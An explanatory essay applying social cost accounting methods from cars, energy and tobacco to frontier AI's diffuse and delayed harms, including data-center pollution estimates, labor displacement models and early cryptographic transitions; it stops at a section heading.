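# Accounting for the Diffuse and Delayed Harms of Frontier AI

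## What social cost accounting is and what makes AI's harms hard to count

Social cost accounting is a method for adding up what a product or activity costs everyone, including people who neither make nor buy it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, trace the underlying idea to the English economist A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 used factory smoke as an example of damage that a product's price leaves out. Economists have since applied the method to cars, fossil fuels and tobacco, usually to inform a tax, a regulation or a choice between technologies.

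Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, raises the same kind of problem. Developers and users pay for chips, electricity and subscriptions. Other people may also bear costs, such as those who live downwind of a power plant that supplies a data center, or those looking for a first job in an office that now gives its junior work to software.

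### Private, external and social cost

The people who decide on an activity pay its private cost, such as fuel for a driver or coal for a power company. An external cost, or externality, falls on other people and is missing from the price. Social cost is the sum of the two.

The National Research Council's *Hidden Costs of Energy* (2010), a study by the research arm of the US national academies, gives an example. A power plant could install equipment that cuts its emissions by 10 tons at a cost of $40 a ton, and each ton does $50 of harm to nearby residents. The equipment would cost the owner $400 and spare the residents $500 of harm, so society would gain $100. But the owner would receive none of the $500 benefit and so has no financial reason to act. A tax of $50 a ton, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, would give the owner a reason to cut emissions.

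Economists call a cost an internality when it falls on the person making the decision but that person doesn't fully account for it. The usual example is a smoker who underestimates the risk of cancer or cannot stop. Whether internalities belong in an account of harm is contested, and the question comes up again with chatbots.

Losses that reach people only through ordinary market prices do not count as external costs. Suppose a company building a power plant hires so many construction workers that local wages rise, and homeowners then pay more to remodel their kitchens. The workers gain as much as the homeowners lose. The National Research Council excludes such effects because correcting them would move money around without increasing the total, though it says they may still deserve a policy response. This rule determines how much of AI's effect on jobs can be counted.

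Total damage is the harm from all units of an activity, average damage is that total divided by the number of units, and marginal damage is what the last unit adds. If every ton of sulfur dioxide does $1,000 of harm, average and marginal damage are equal. If a pollutant accumulates, each further ton does more harm than the one before, and the average understates what the next ton will do. Policymakers mostly need the marginal figure, because removing a ton is worthwhile only when the damage from that ton exceeds the cost of removing it, however large the total damage is. Similarly, the relevant harm in deciding whether to release an AI model is what that release adds to a world that already contains many other models.

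Present value expresses future losses in today's money. Damage of D dollars in t years has a present value of D/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, $100 of damage ten years away has a present value of about $74.

### The value of a statistical life

To include deaths in the same total as medical bills, economists need a money value for preventing a death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk, for example by buying a safer car or taking a safer job at lower pay. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard illustration. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would lower the group's expected deaths by one. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100, or $10 million,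 which is the value of a statistical life. It does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects growth in prices and real incomes.

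Federal agencies have used such values for decades, but in January 2026 EPA stopped putting dollar figures on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency argued that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision" and said it would still consider health effects without pricing them. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that EPA had published confidence ranges alongside its estimates for decades. They add that the agency kept reporting industry's compliance costs in dollars and devoted six lines to the uncertainty in those costs.

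Hubbell and Krupnick seem to have the stronger argument on fine particles, since the evidence linking exposure to early death is extensive and EPA applied its doubts to only one side of its cost-benefit analysis. The worry about false precision is more justified for AI, where most harms lack comparable evidence.

### What earlier accounts set out to settle

Some analysts held that fuel taxes and tolls left much of the cost of driving unpaid, while others, including the chairman of President George H. W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, held that existing taxes already covered it. Because the disagreement was so wide, Delucchi (1998) set out in *The Annualized Social Cost of Motor-Vehicle Use in the US* to rebuild the estimates using one consistent framework.

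In the early 1990s, state utility commissions wanted an "adder", a sum equal to the marginal damage from each type of power plant, so that utilities would weigh pollution when deciding which type to build. In 2005 Congress asked for a broader estimate of the costs and benefits of energy that market prices leave out, covering health, the environment, security and infrastructure. Climate policy needed a separate figure, the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of all future damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

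In 1994 the federal cigarette tax was 24 cents a pack, and proposals in Washington ranged from 69 cents to two dollars. Viscusi (1994), in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, asked what tax would match the harm smokers do to others and any harm they do to themselves by misjudging the risk. Manning and Keeler (1989) had earlier estimated the costs that smokers and drinkers impose on others through shared insurance and pensions.

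### Diffuse and delayed harm

A harm is diffuse when it consists of small losses to many people, with no single traceable cause. It is delayed when a long time passes between exposure and damage. Diffuse harms can be large but easy to overlook. If an activity raised the yearly risk of death by one in a million for 100 million people, none of them would notice, but 100 would be expected to die each year, a loss of $1.42 billion at the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life.

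Six AI harms fit one or both definitions.

| Harm | How the loss arises | Who bears it | Diffuse? | Delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant pollution | Data centers draw electricity from plants that emit fine particles and carbon dioxide | People downwind; later generations | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud | AI makes deception and break-ins cheaper | Victims; everyone who pays for defenses | Partly | Rarely |
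| Lost entry-level jobs | Firms give junior tasks to AI and hire fewer beginners | Would-be recruits; employers who later need experienced staff | Yes | Partly |
| Eroded skills | People stop practicing what AI does for them | Users; those who rely on their competence | Yes | Yes |
| Dependence on chatbots | Repeated use displaces a person's own judgment or company | Mainly users; their families | Yes | Yes |
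| Unreliable information | False or unchecked content becomes cheap to produce | Readers, platforms, public institutions | Yes | Partly |

The existing method applies most directly to pollution, because soot does the same damage whether the electricity runs a data center or a steel mill. Higher electricity bills are harder to classify. Faivre and Cen treat them as a likely externality for residents near data centers. Under the National Research Council's rule, though, a bill that rises because more customers compete for power is a market effect, like the homeowners' remodeling costs. Faivre and Cen have a stronger case when utilities build capacity for data centers that then use less than forecast, and regulators let the utilities recover the shortfall from households. Ohio has tried to prevent this by making large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for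 up to 12 years.

The rule on market prices also excludes much of what displaced workers lose. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing labor is not in itself an externality, and they look for the external part in lower payroll-tax revenue, heavier use of public support and idle skills. Ioannis Ioannou, in London Business School's *The governance gap at the heart of the AI boom*, points to a slower effect. The consulting firm McKinsey runs 20,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 employees. If firms like it hire fewer beginners, professions could run short of experienced people years later, and responsibility would be spread across the developer, the firm and the clients who wanted lower fees. This is a conjecture, and testing it would take a decade of hiring data.

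Eroded skills are partly an internality and partly an external cost. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) separates the two in a theoretical model where society's ability to check what AI produces depends on the skills of the whole population. A person who lets a skill lapse considers its future value to themselves, μᴰ, but ignores its value to everyone who benefits from a population able to catch errors. A planner would count both and set a higher value, μᴾ. The external cost of each unit of practice forgone is the difference, μᴾ − μᴰ. The model shows why the gap would exist, but measuring it would take data on how fast skills fade and how often other people's checking prevents a loss.

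Even the existence of harm is uncertain when people depend on chatbots. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder to consider. Causation is also hard to establish, because an isolated user may have turned to the assistant out of loneliness rather than become isolated by using it. Li and colleagues call the case illustrative and cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. The average effect across all users could therefore be near zero even if some people benefit and others are badly harmed.

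Fraud and false content leave more evidence, such as a stolen sum or a fabricated article, but the time and money that everyone else spends on checking and on security go unrecorded.

Official reporting rules do little to fill such gaps. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The paper uses as a test case the sexualized deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok, which peaked at roughly 6,700 images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the pattern across millions reaches 4 or 5. The omission in SB 53 is fixable, since European rules for banks already require firms to group computer failures that share a root cause.

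Companies' reports to investors also leave out many of AI's harms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with corporate securities disclosures and found that the disclosures covered fewer than half of the discrimination and privacy incidents and almost none of the harms to society at large. Its explanation is that people who can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere turn their loss into a financial risk for the company. When a loss is spread thinly over the public, hardly anyone has reason to do so.

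### Where AI departs from the precedents

AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a study that followed chatbot users for even two years would describe models that most people had stopped using. Viscusi complained in 1994 that estimates of the risks of smoking were similarly out of date, because tar levels in cigarettes had fallen sharply over several decades.

The uses of AI are also far more varied. A ton of sulfur dioxide is much like any other ton from the same smokestack, so a figure such as $1,000 a ton is meaningful. A thousand words from a language model may be a cover letter, a medical explanation or a phishing email, so no single damage figure covers them all.

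Almost everyone is exposed to AI. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still read AI-written text, receive AI-written scams and apply to employers that screen candidates with AI. For several of the harms in the table, it is therefore hard to find unexposed people for comparison. Researchers studying smoking had a large group of nonsmokers to compare with, because only about a quarter of American adults smoked when Viscusi wrote.

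AI also benefits people who do not pay for it. The National Research Council left the benefits of energy out of its study because it regarded them as largely internal, already reflected in prices or policy. The plants that emit carbon also supply light and heat, so Ioannou overstates the difference when he contrasts AI with carbon emissions, which he calls "a pure negative". But more of AI's benefit may go unpriced. A medical discovery that AI speeds up, for example, can help patients who never pay the developer. An account of external costs alone could therefore support a tax or a delay that leaves society worse off, even if every figure were correct.

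The steps of social cost accounting are deciding what to count, tracing the damage, valuing the losses, attributing them to a source, forecasting them, and discounting those that come later. The question is which of these steps carry over to frontier AI.

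## Deciding what to count and what to compare it with, as was done for cars

Delucchi's study of motor vehicles runs to 21 reports, based on US data from 1990 and 1991. Before estimating anything, he had to decide what counts as a cost of driving and which world without driving to compare it with. Anyone accounting for the harms of AI faces the same decisions, and they can change the answer more than better data would.

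### What counts as a cost

Delucchi decides what to count by opportunity cost, which is whatever people give up because of an activity. A resource is a cost of driving only if a change in the amount of driving would change how much of that resource people use. Gasoline therefore counts, but general spending on schools and hospitals does not, because it would be the same with fewer cars. Some other items are only loosely linked to driving. Less driving would cut tailpipe pollution at once, but it would reduce military spending in the Persian Gulf only if oil imports fell and Congress then decided that the region mattered less. Delucchi put that spending at $0.8 billion to $8.5 billion a year and warned against relying on figures for such tenuous links.

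Under this test, an accounting of AI includes a data center's electricity. It excludes the salary of a teacher whom the school would employ anyway, even if she now checks essays for AI-written passages, but it includes the hours she takes from other work to check them.

A cost also has to be measured against an alternative. Delucchi compared the real country with an imaginary one where people and goods reach the same places without using any time, labor, materials or energy. Travel brings the same benefits in both, so the two differ only in cost. He chose this comparison because the value of trips with no good substitute is unknown, so nobody can credibly estimate the benefit of all driving. He still had no doubt that the benefits vastly exceed the costs.

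This comparison works for the resources that AI uses, because one can imagine a world with the same essays, code and diagnoses but no chips or power plants. It fails for misuse, where the output itself does the harm. The imaginary world can keep a car trip and drop the exhaust, but if it keeps everything that models write, it also keeps the phishing emails. Delucchi's treatment of crime suggests a better comparison for fraud. He counted crimes linked to motor vehicles but subtracted those that offenders would have committed in some other way.

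Roads and cars last for years, so their cost has to be spread over time. Delucchi converted the replacement cost of each asset into equal yearly payments over the asset's life, using an inflation-adjusted interest rate. For a replacement cost K, a life of n years and a rate r, the yearly cost is K × r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ). At 3 percent, a $100 million bridge that lasts 50 years costs about $3.9 million a year. The same sum spent on AI chips costs $21.8 million a year if the chips last five years and $35.4 million if they last three, so the yearly cost depends heavily on the assumed life.

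In *Some Conceptual and Methodological Issues in the Analysis of the Social Cost*, Delucchi (1996) explains why he abandoned the seemingly simpler question of what motor vehicles cost in 1990. The answer depends on when one imagines driving stopped. If it had stopped on January 1, 1990, the country would already have paid for its roads and could not have saved that money, but if it had stopped decades earlier, the roads would not have been there. AI models raise the same difficulty. By the time a developer considers releasing a model, it has already paid for training, and the power plants have already emitted the pollution. That spending and pollution are relevant to the decision to train a model but not to the decision to release it.

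### Six categories, for cars and for AI

Delucchi sorted costs by whether and how they reach the person who decides to drive, because different gaps between price and cost need different remedies. He also separated costs that markets value in dollars from costs they don't, such as pain. The table gives his yearly total for each category in billions of 1991 dollars, along with an AI example.

| Category | Example for cars | Yearly cost | Example for AI |
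|---|---|---|---|
| Personal nonmonetary costs | Drivers' own unpaid travel time | 527–968 | Time users spend checking answers |
| Priced private goods | Vehicles, fuel, repairs | 827–980 | Computing behind a paid subscription |
| Bundled private goods | "Free" parking at a shopping mall | 76–279 | AI features in office software with no separate charge |
| Public-sector goods and services | Highways | 123–243 | Police work on AI-enabled fraud |
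| Monetary externalities | Repair bills caused by uninsured drivers | 43–104 | Extra security spending by firms that face AI-enabled attacks |
| Nonmonetary externalities | Illness from exhaust | 68–730 | Illness from power-plant pollution |
| Total | | 1,664–3,304 | |

The two external categories together come to between $111 billion and $834 billion, or 7 to 25 percent of the total. The largest item is unpaid travel time, excluding delays caused by other drivers, at $407 billion to $629 billion.

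An external cost can fall on other users of the same technology. Motorists as a group bear the cost of congestion, but each one ignores the delay to the cars behind, so Delucchi counts that delay as external. Similarly, each job applicant who uses AI to send out hundreds of applications makes the others' applications harder to notice, and that cost is external even if every applicant uses AI.

Faivre and Cen instead group AI's external costs by source, such as job loss, environmental damage and cyberattacks. Their entry for cyberattacks combines losses to firms, governments and infrastructure operators. Delucchi's categories would separate public spending, which appears in budgets, from private losses, which are harder to find.

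### How far to trust the totals

Delucchi graded the analysis behind each estimate. An A1 means a detailed and largely original study of primary data, a B means reliance on other researchers' estimates, and a D means judgment. The grades are a poor guide to precision. The estimate of health damage from road dust has an A1 but ranges from $3.0 billion to $153.5 billion, while the estimate of damage from leaking fuel tanks has a D but ranges only from $0.1 billion to $0.5 billion. Many entries in an AI account would deserve a D today, and a narrow range for one of them should not be taken as a sign that the estimate is reliable.

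He left some items blank, including habitat loss and people's fear of traffic, and cautioned that omitted costs may not be trivial. The true cost could also fall outside his low and high figures, because he did not cover every effect or every opinion in the literature. He declined to offer a best guess between them.

Delucchi also warned readers not to divide the total unpriced costs by gallons of gasoline and treat the result as the right fuel tax. Congestion varies with place and hour, and the harm from smog depends on how many people breathe it. A uniform tax per word of AI output would likewise ignore differences in harm. He thought a gasoline tax might be the best remedy for only one external cost, carbon dioxide. He also objected to comparing his total with gross national product, which leaves out unpaid time and other things that nobody sells. In *The Social Cost of Motor Vehicle Use*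 (Delucchi, 1997), he concluded that such an analysis contributes "only modestly" to efficiency, which is one of society's several goals for transportation, and that people care at least as much about equity, opportunity and justice.

### Choosing a unit

Dividing a total cost by miles driven gives an average that can be far from the cost of one more mile. An extra car at rush hour may delay hundreds of people, while one on an empty road delays nobody. Delucchi found that the health damage from air pollution rises almost in proportion to emissions, so the average is good enough for that harm.

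He also preferred the average for costs that rise in steps. Driving one mile less will not change the size of the highway patrol, but many such reductions together will, and nobody knows in advance which one will trigger the change. By the same reasoning, when a utility builds a power plant for data centers, each query should be assigned an average share of the cost, even though no single query caused the plant to be built.

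For AI, analysts also have to choose what to divide by. The token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word, suits electricity use. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats it as a physical quantity whose energy use can be measured, and estimates that 326 terawatt-hours, the projected US allocation for AI in 2028, could support 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or half a watt-hour per thousand tokens. But the same model can use different amounts of energy per token. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), storing a model's numbers at lower precision can cut energy per token by roughly 40 to 75 percent. The token is useless as a unit for fraud, because the harm does not depend on the length of the text.

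Other harms need other units. Dependence and lost skills build up in people, so cost per user fits them better. Cost per model suits training, because a model is trained once regardless of how many people use it. Cost per release suits decisions about access. One model can have several releases, such as a trial for selected security firms, a public launch and a version that anyone can download. Each release reaches different people and leaves the developer with different controls.

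The average harm across all AI models is a poor estimate of the harm that any one release adds. Suppose 50 models together enable $5 billion of fraud a year, or $100 million each on average. With that same average, the next model may add almost nothing if fraudsters already have all the help they can use, or billions if it is the first that can run an entire scam unattended.

### Choosing a baseline for a release

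Let H₁ be the harm in a world where the release happens and H₀ the harm in the baseline. The marginal harm is H₁ − H₀, and it depends heavily on which baseline the analyst picks.

A baseline with no AI is useful for judging whether society would be better off without the technology. Using it to assess a single release, however, would count fraud that older models already made possible as harm from the newest one. Comparing the new model with the developer's previous one avoids that mistake, but it overstates the added harm if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model. A third baseline includes what competitors are likely to offer. If a rival will release an equivalent model in three months, the release only makes the harm start three months sooner.

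The competitor baseline comes closest to measuring what one company's decision changes, but it is also the easiest to abuse. If five developers each assume the other four will go ahead, each finds its own marginal harm close to zero, even though together they cause all of it. The baseline also depends on a guess about rivals' plans, and a launch may push rivals to hurry. The comparison should therefore match what the decision-maker controls. A government that can restrict all five developers should compare a world where all of them release with one where none does. A company can reasonably use the competitor baseline, but it should also publish the comparison with its own previous model, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the guess about rivals.

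Benefits need the same baseline as harms. If B stands for benefits, the net gain is (B₁ − B₀) − (H₁ − H₀), where world 0 is the same in both brackets. If a developer argues that criminals would soon have had a rival's model, it cannot also take credit for every patient the new model helps. The rival's model would have helped most of those patients. The same rule requires a critic who blames one release for all AI fraud to credit that release with all of AI's medical uses.

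### Separating transfers from real costs

Delucchi estimated the cost of priced goods by subtracting taxes and producer surplus, which is revenue in excess of cost, from sales revenue. Both are transfers, since one party gains what another loses. If an AI company sells below cost, its revenue understates the resources it uses, and the correction could be an addition instead. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study by a software vendor, cites a projection that OpenAI's operating losses would exceed $74 billion in 2028, mainly because of spending on computing.

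Lost wages are mostly a transfer as well. Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year, which is what her work is worth, and replaces her with software that uses $20,000 of chips and electricity a year. She loses $60,000 and the firm gains $40,000. While she is out of work, society is $20,000 a year worse off, less whatever her free time is worth to her. If she then finds a job at $45,000, her loss falls to $15,000 while the firm gains $40,000, so society is $25,000 a year better off than before the layoff. Counting her lost wages as a social cost would overstate the harm while she is unemployed and turn a gain into a loss afterward. The social costs are her months out of work, the job search, any retraining and the distress. Her lasting loss of $15,000 a year still matters for fairness, and it belongs in a separate table of who gains and who loses.

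Increases in electricity bills can also include both transfers and real costs. Suppose households in a region buy a million megawatt-hours a year, and demand from a data center raises the price from $50 to $55 per megawatt-hour. Their bills rise by $5 million. If generating their electricity costs no more than before, the whole increase goes to the owners of the power plants and is a transfer. If $2 million of it pays for a power line that only the data center needs, that part is a real cost of the data center that households are paying.

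A transfer cancels out only if the account includes both the payer and the recipient. American drivers push up the price of oil, so other American buyers pay more for it. Delucchi counted the part of this extra payment that goes to foreign producers, $3.8 billion to $8.0 billion, as a cost to the United States, though it would cancel out in a global account. A European account of AI could likewise count the profits that American developers earn in Europe as a cost.

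### Whether layoffs also destroy demand

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that layoffs do more than redistribute money. People who lose their jobs spend less, and the firm that dismissed them bears only a small part of the lost sales, while its competitors bear the rest.

In their model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each firm can automate a share α of its tasks and saves s = w − c on each one, where w is the wage and c is the cost of AI. Each further task is harder to automate, which adds a cost of kα. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of the pay they lose. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w from the industry's sales.

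A firm deciding on its own bears only ℓ/N of that loss, so it automates until kα = s − ℓ/N. Firms maximizing their joint profit would count the whole loss and stop at kα = s − ℓ. The difference in α is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors.

The paper's example uses a wage of 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, which gives s = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. With seven firms and k = 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all would earn more if each automated 35 percent. Workers' total income is also lower at 65 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call the result a deadweight loss, meaning that no one else gains what firms and workers lose.

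That conclusion depends on how they treat prices. In the basic model, every firm produces the same quantity however much it automates. When spending falls, the price drops until everything sells, so buyers keep the money that firms lose in revenue. Under the National Research Council's rule, this looks like a market effect rather than a real cost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by adding up wages and profits in dollars. When they extend the model to AI that raises output, they concede that this measure understates what buyers gain from lower prices.

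The model does include some real waste, because firms pay for AI while the people it replaces sit idle, but this is the same problem as the bookkeeper's. A separate demand externality would arise only if prices adjusted slowly, so that falling sales reduced production and put even more people out of work. This can happen in a recession, but the model leaves it out.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the product. If they spent half, automation in the seven-firm example would fall only from 65 to 61 percent under the paper's formula. The replacement rate η matters more. At η = 1 the gap closes, and above 1, when displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which suggests that η is below 1. The model also covers a single industry and has no central bank to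 respond to weak spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worse across many industries, since people who lose their pay cut back everywhere. But firms' savings may also add to spending elsewhere, so the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

Their theory can be tested, because it predicts that profits will fall as layoffs spread through industries with many competitors. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to show. For now, the demand effect belongs in an account as a scenario, on a separate line from idle labor.

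### Costs that arrive before release

Harm can begin before a developer releases anything. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their own switch to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, eight companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft had backed the US government's call for organizations to switch as soon as possible (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Much of the cost will therefore fall on organizations that had no part in building or testing the models.

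Most of the cost of switching to quantum-resistant encryption fails Delucchi's test, because the switch was coming anyway. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who in July described the transition as already in progress. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators of US national security systems already faced a January 1 deadline. AI changed the timing. Suppose a switch costs an organization $100 million and moves from five years away to one. At a 3 percent discount rate, the present value of that cost rises from $86 million to $97 million, so AI has added $11 million, plus the cost of rushed work and of equipment scrapped early.

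Switching to quantum-resistant encryption earlier also has advantages. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the National Security Agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An organization that plans for the switch now may avoid buying such equipment. The agency also says that delay increases costs, according to *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026).

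The weaknesses existed before AI found them, so whether the discovery counts as a harm depends on the baseline. If a hostile government would have found them first and kept quiet, early discovery may have prevented damage far larger than the cost of haste. If nobody would have found them for decades without AI, that cost counts as part of the cost of developing AI. Because two companies found weaknesses separately, each could argue, as the five developers could, that the world would look much the same without its own model.

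The stage at which researchers find a flaw matters too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used its model Claude Mythos Preview in July to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, so finding it at that stage was almost entirely beneficial.

An account that began on the day of release would leave out all of this. Faivre and Cen include precautionary costs among the external costs of catastrophic risk even when no catastrophe follows. Money spent on switching standards early is one such cost, and it belongs in an account of the decision to build and test such models. An account of a later decision to release one of them should leave that money out, like the roads that already existed in 1990, and count only the further haste that the release itself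 would cause.

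## Tracing physical damage from power plants and data centers to a dollar figure

Analysts estimate the harm from a power plant by following its emissions to the people who breathe them, a chain they call an impact pathway. It runs from electricity use to emissions, then to the concentration of pollution in the air, the number of people exposed, the number who die and the dollar value of those deaths. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) traces this pathway for about 2,800 data centers operating in 2025.

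### From a server to a death

Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from a commercial database that lists the power use of each site. He calculates a site's yearly electricity use in megawatt-hours as

MWh = (kW/1,000) × PUE × 8,760 × LF

Here kW is the power rating of the computers, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the whole building's power divided by the computers' power. LF, the load factor, is the fraction of capacity in use, which Muller sets at 55 percent. A site with 100 megawatts of computers and a PUE of 1.3 would use about 626,000 megawatt-hours a year.

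Muller multiplies this figure by the average emissions per megawatt-hour in the site's grid region. A computer model called AP4 then converts tons of emissions into concentrations of fine particles (at most 2.5 micrometers across) in every county of the contiguous United States. Some of these particles leave the smokestack as soot, while others form in the air from sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, often far downwind. Masley notes in *A crash course on US air pollution* that fine particles can stay in the air for four to seven days.

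AP4 combines the added concentration with data on who lives in each county:

M = Pop × γ × (1 − 1/exp(β × ΔPM))

M is the number of deaths the added pollution causes in a year in one age group in one county. Pop is the number of people in that group, and γ is their usual chance of dying in a year. ΔPM is the added concentration in micrograms per cubic meter, and β measures how steeply death rates rise with concentration. The sum of M over all age groups and counties is the national toll.

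A damage function converts an amount of exposure into an amount of harm. Here β is the approximate fractional increase in the death rate for each additional microgram of pollution per cubic meter of air. Estimates of β come from studies that followed large groups of Americans for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier places. COBRA, a similar model from EPA, uses a low value of 0.00639 and a high value of 0.01133. Suppose pollution rises by 0.1 micrograms per cubic meter in a county of a million people, 1 percent of whom die in a normal year. The low value gives 6.4 extra deaths and the high value gives 11.3. Muller values each death at about $10 million, which puts the damage at about $64 million or $113 million.

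For changes this small, doubling the pollution almost exactly doubles the deaths. Researchers have found no safe level of fine particles, so even a tiny increase across a large city adds to the harm. Muller estimates that data centers' air pollution causes more than $10 million of damage a year in each of Houston, Dallas and San Antonio, though no one could identify the individuals who died from it. He leaves out illness, partly to avoid counting the same person for both an asthma emergency and an early death.

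### What one more ton of carbon dioxide costs

Carbon dioxide needs a different calculation, because it does the same damage wherever it is emitted and goes on doing it for generations. To find the social cost of carbon, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, with the only difference being an extra ton of emissions in one year. They then calculate

SCC = Σ (D′ₜ − Dₜ)/(1 + r)^t

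where D′ₜ is the damage in year t with the extra ton, Dₜ is the damage without it, and r is the discount rate. If the ton added $2 of damage every year for a century, the undiscounted total would be $200 and the present value at 2 percent would be $86.

Such a model has four parts. The first projects population, income and emissions, because the harm from one more ton of emissions depends on how much carbon is already in the air and how much people have to lose. The second, a climate component, converts emissions into temperatures and sea levels. The third, a damage function, converts warming into losses such as failed crops, deaths from heat and flooded property. The fourth, discounting, converts future losses into present value.

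Modelers can choose among many damage functions. In a simple one, losses grow with the square of warming. If 2.5 degrees of warming costs 2 percent of output, 5 degrees costs 8 percent, and a ton emitted into a warmer world does more harm. Other models assume that warming slows economic growth, so each year's loss carries over into later years. Modelers must also decide whether people become less vulnerable as they get richer. Tol (2024), in *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*, finds that 81.5 percent of published estimates assume no change in vulnerability. Those that assume falling vulnerability are about $34 lower per ton of carbon dioxide.

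Tol's database holds 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their mean is about $112 per ton of carbon dioxide, but the most common values are $14 to $20. A minority of very high estimates pulls up the mean. The papers he added most recently average $171.

Well-known individual estimates also differ widely. Sustainable Brands' *Social Cost of Carbon More Than Triple the Current Federal Estimate* reports $185 from a study in *Nature*, when the federal government was using $51. According to UC Davis' *The High Cost of Carbon*, a team led by the university estimated just over $280 by including effects that other models leave out. Researchers at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography added damage to the ocean, which raised their estimate by $46.20, to $97.20, as Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) reports. An outside expert quoted by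 van Deelen (2026), in *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles*, called their economic steps "very reasonable". But their total is about half the $190 that EPA published in 2023, so the researchers' starting model can matter more than whether they include the ocean.

The discount rate also matters, because most of the damage comes late. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Sukhoi, 2026) describes a Stanford study that estimates the damage through 2100 from a ton emitted in 1990 at about ten times the damage it had done by 2020.

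### What Muller found

Muller estimates that US data centers used 251 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 5 to 6 percent of the country's electricity, and caused $24.6 billion of damage. Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of that, and local air pollution for the other $4.6 billion.

Muller uses EPA's $190 a ton, which implies emissions of about 105 million tons. The table applies other values to the same tonnage, ignoring small differences in dollar year. Only the $50 and $190 rows are Muller's own.

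| Social cost of carbon | Basis | Greenhouse damage | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Earlier federal figure | $5.3 billion | $9.9 billion |
| $97 | Study that adds ocean damage | $10.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| $112 | Mean of Tol's database | $11.8 billion | $16.4 billion |
| $190 | EPA, 2023 | $20.0 billion | $24.6 billion |
| $280 | Study led by UC Davis | $29.5 billion | $34.1 billion |

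Muller gives a range of $10 billion to $33 billion, but he changes only one assumption at a time. The low end uses $50 a ton, and the high end assumes that data centers run at 75 percent of capacity. Assuming instead that deaths rise more steeply with particle pollution would give $30.7 billion. Combining that assumption with 75 percent capacity would give about $42 billion, so his range understates the uncertainty.

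Data centers in Virginia cause $4.3 billion of the damage and those in Texas cause $3.2 billion, which together is 30 percent of the national total. Damage per megawatt-hour depends on what the local power plants burn, and is $66 in Oregon and $152 in Iowa. In six of the ten states with the most damage, this figure exceeds the average price businesses pay for electricity. Businesses in Nebraska pay $88 per megawatt-hour, and each megawatt-hour causes another $140 in damage.

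In North Dakota, the damage is $665 million, more than five times the $121 million that data processing and hosting add to the state's economy. In Wyoming, it is about twice the industry's contribution, and nationally it is 5 percent of what the industry adds. California has 37 percent of the industry's output but only 2 percent of the damage. Income and harm arise in different places, but comparing them within North Dakota is a poor test of whether its data centers are worth having, because many of the people who benefit from the computing live elsewhere.

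The data include 121 cryptocurrency mines, which have nothing to do with AI and account for about a fifth of both the electricity and the damage.

Planned data centers would use another 210 terawatt-hours and add $20.8 billion of damage, an increase of 85 percent. Those in Virginia would add $6.9 billion, and Missouri's damage would rise by nine times its current level. Muller's figures imply that the new sites would do as much harm per megawatt-hour as today's. These estimates are uncertain because future power plants may be cleaner or dirtier and developers will not build every project they announce.

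### How much of the damage comes from AI

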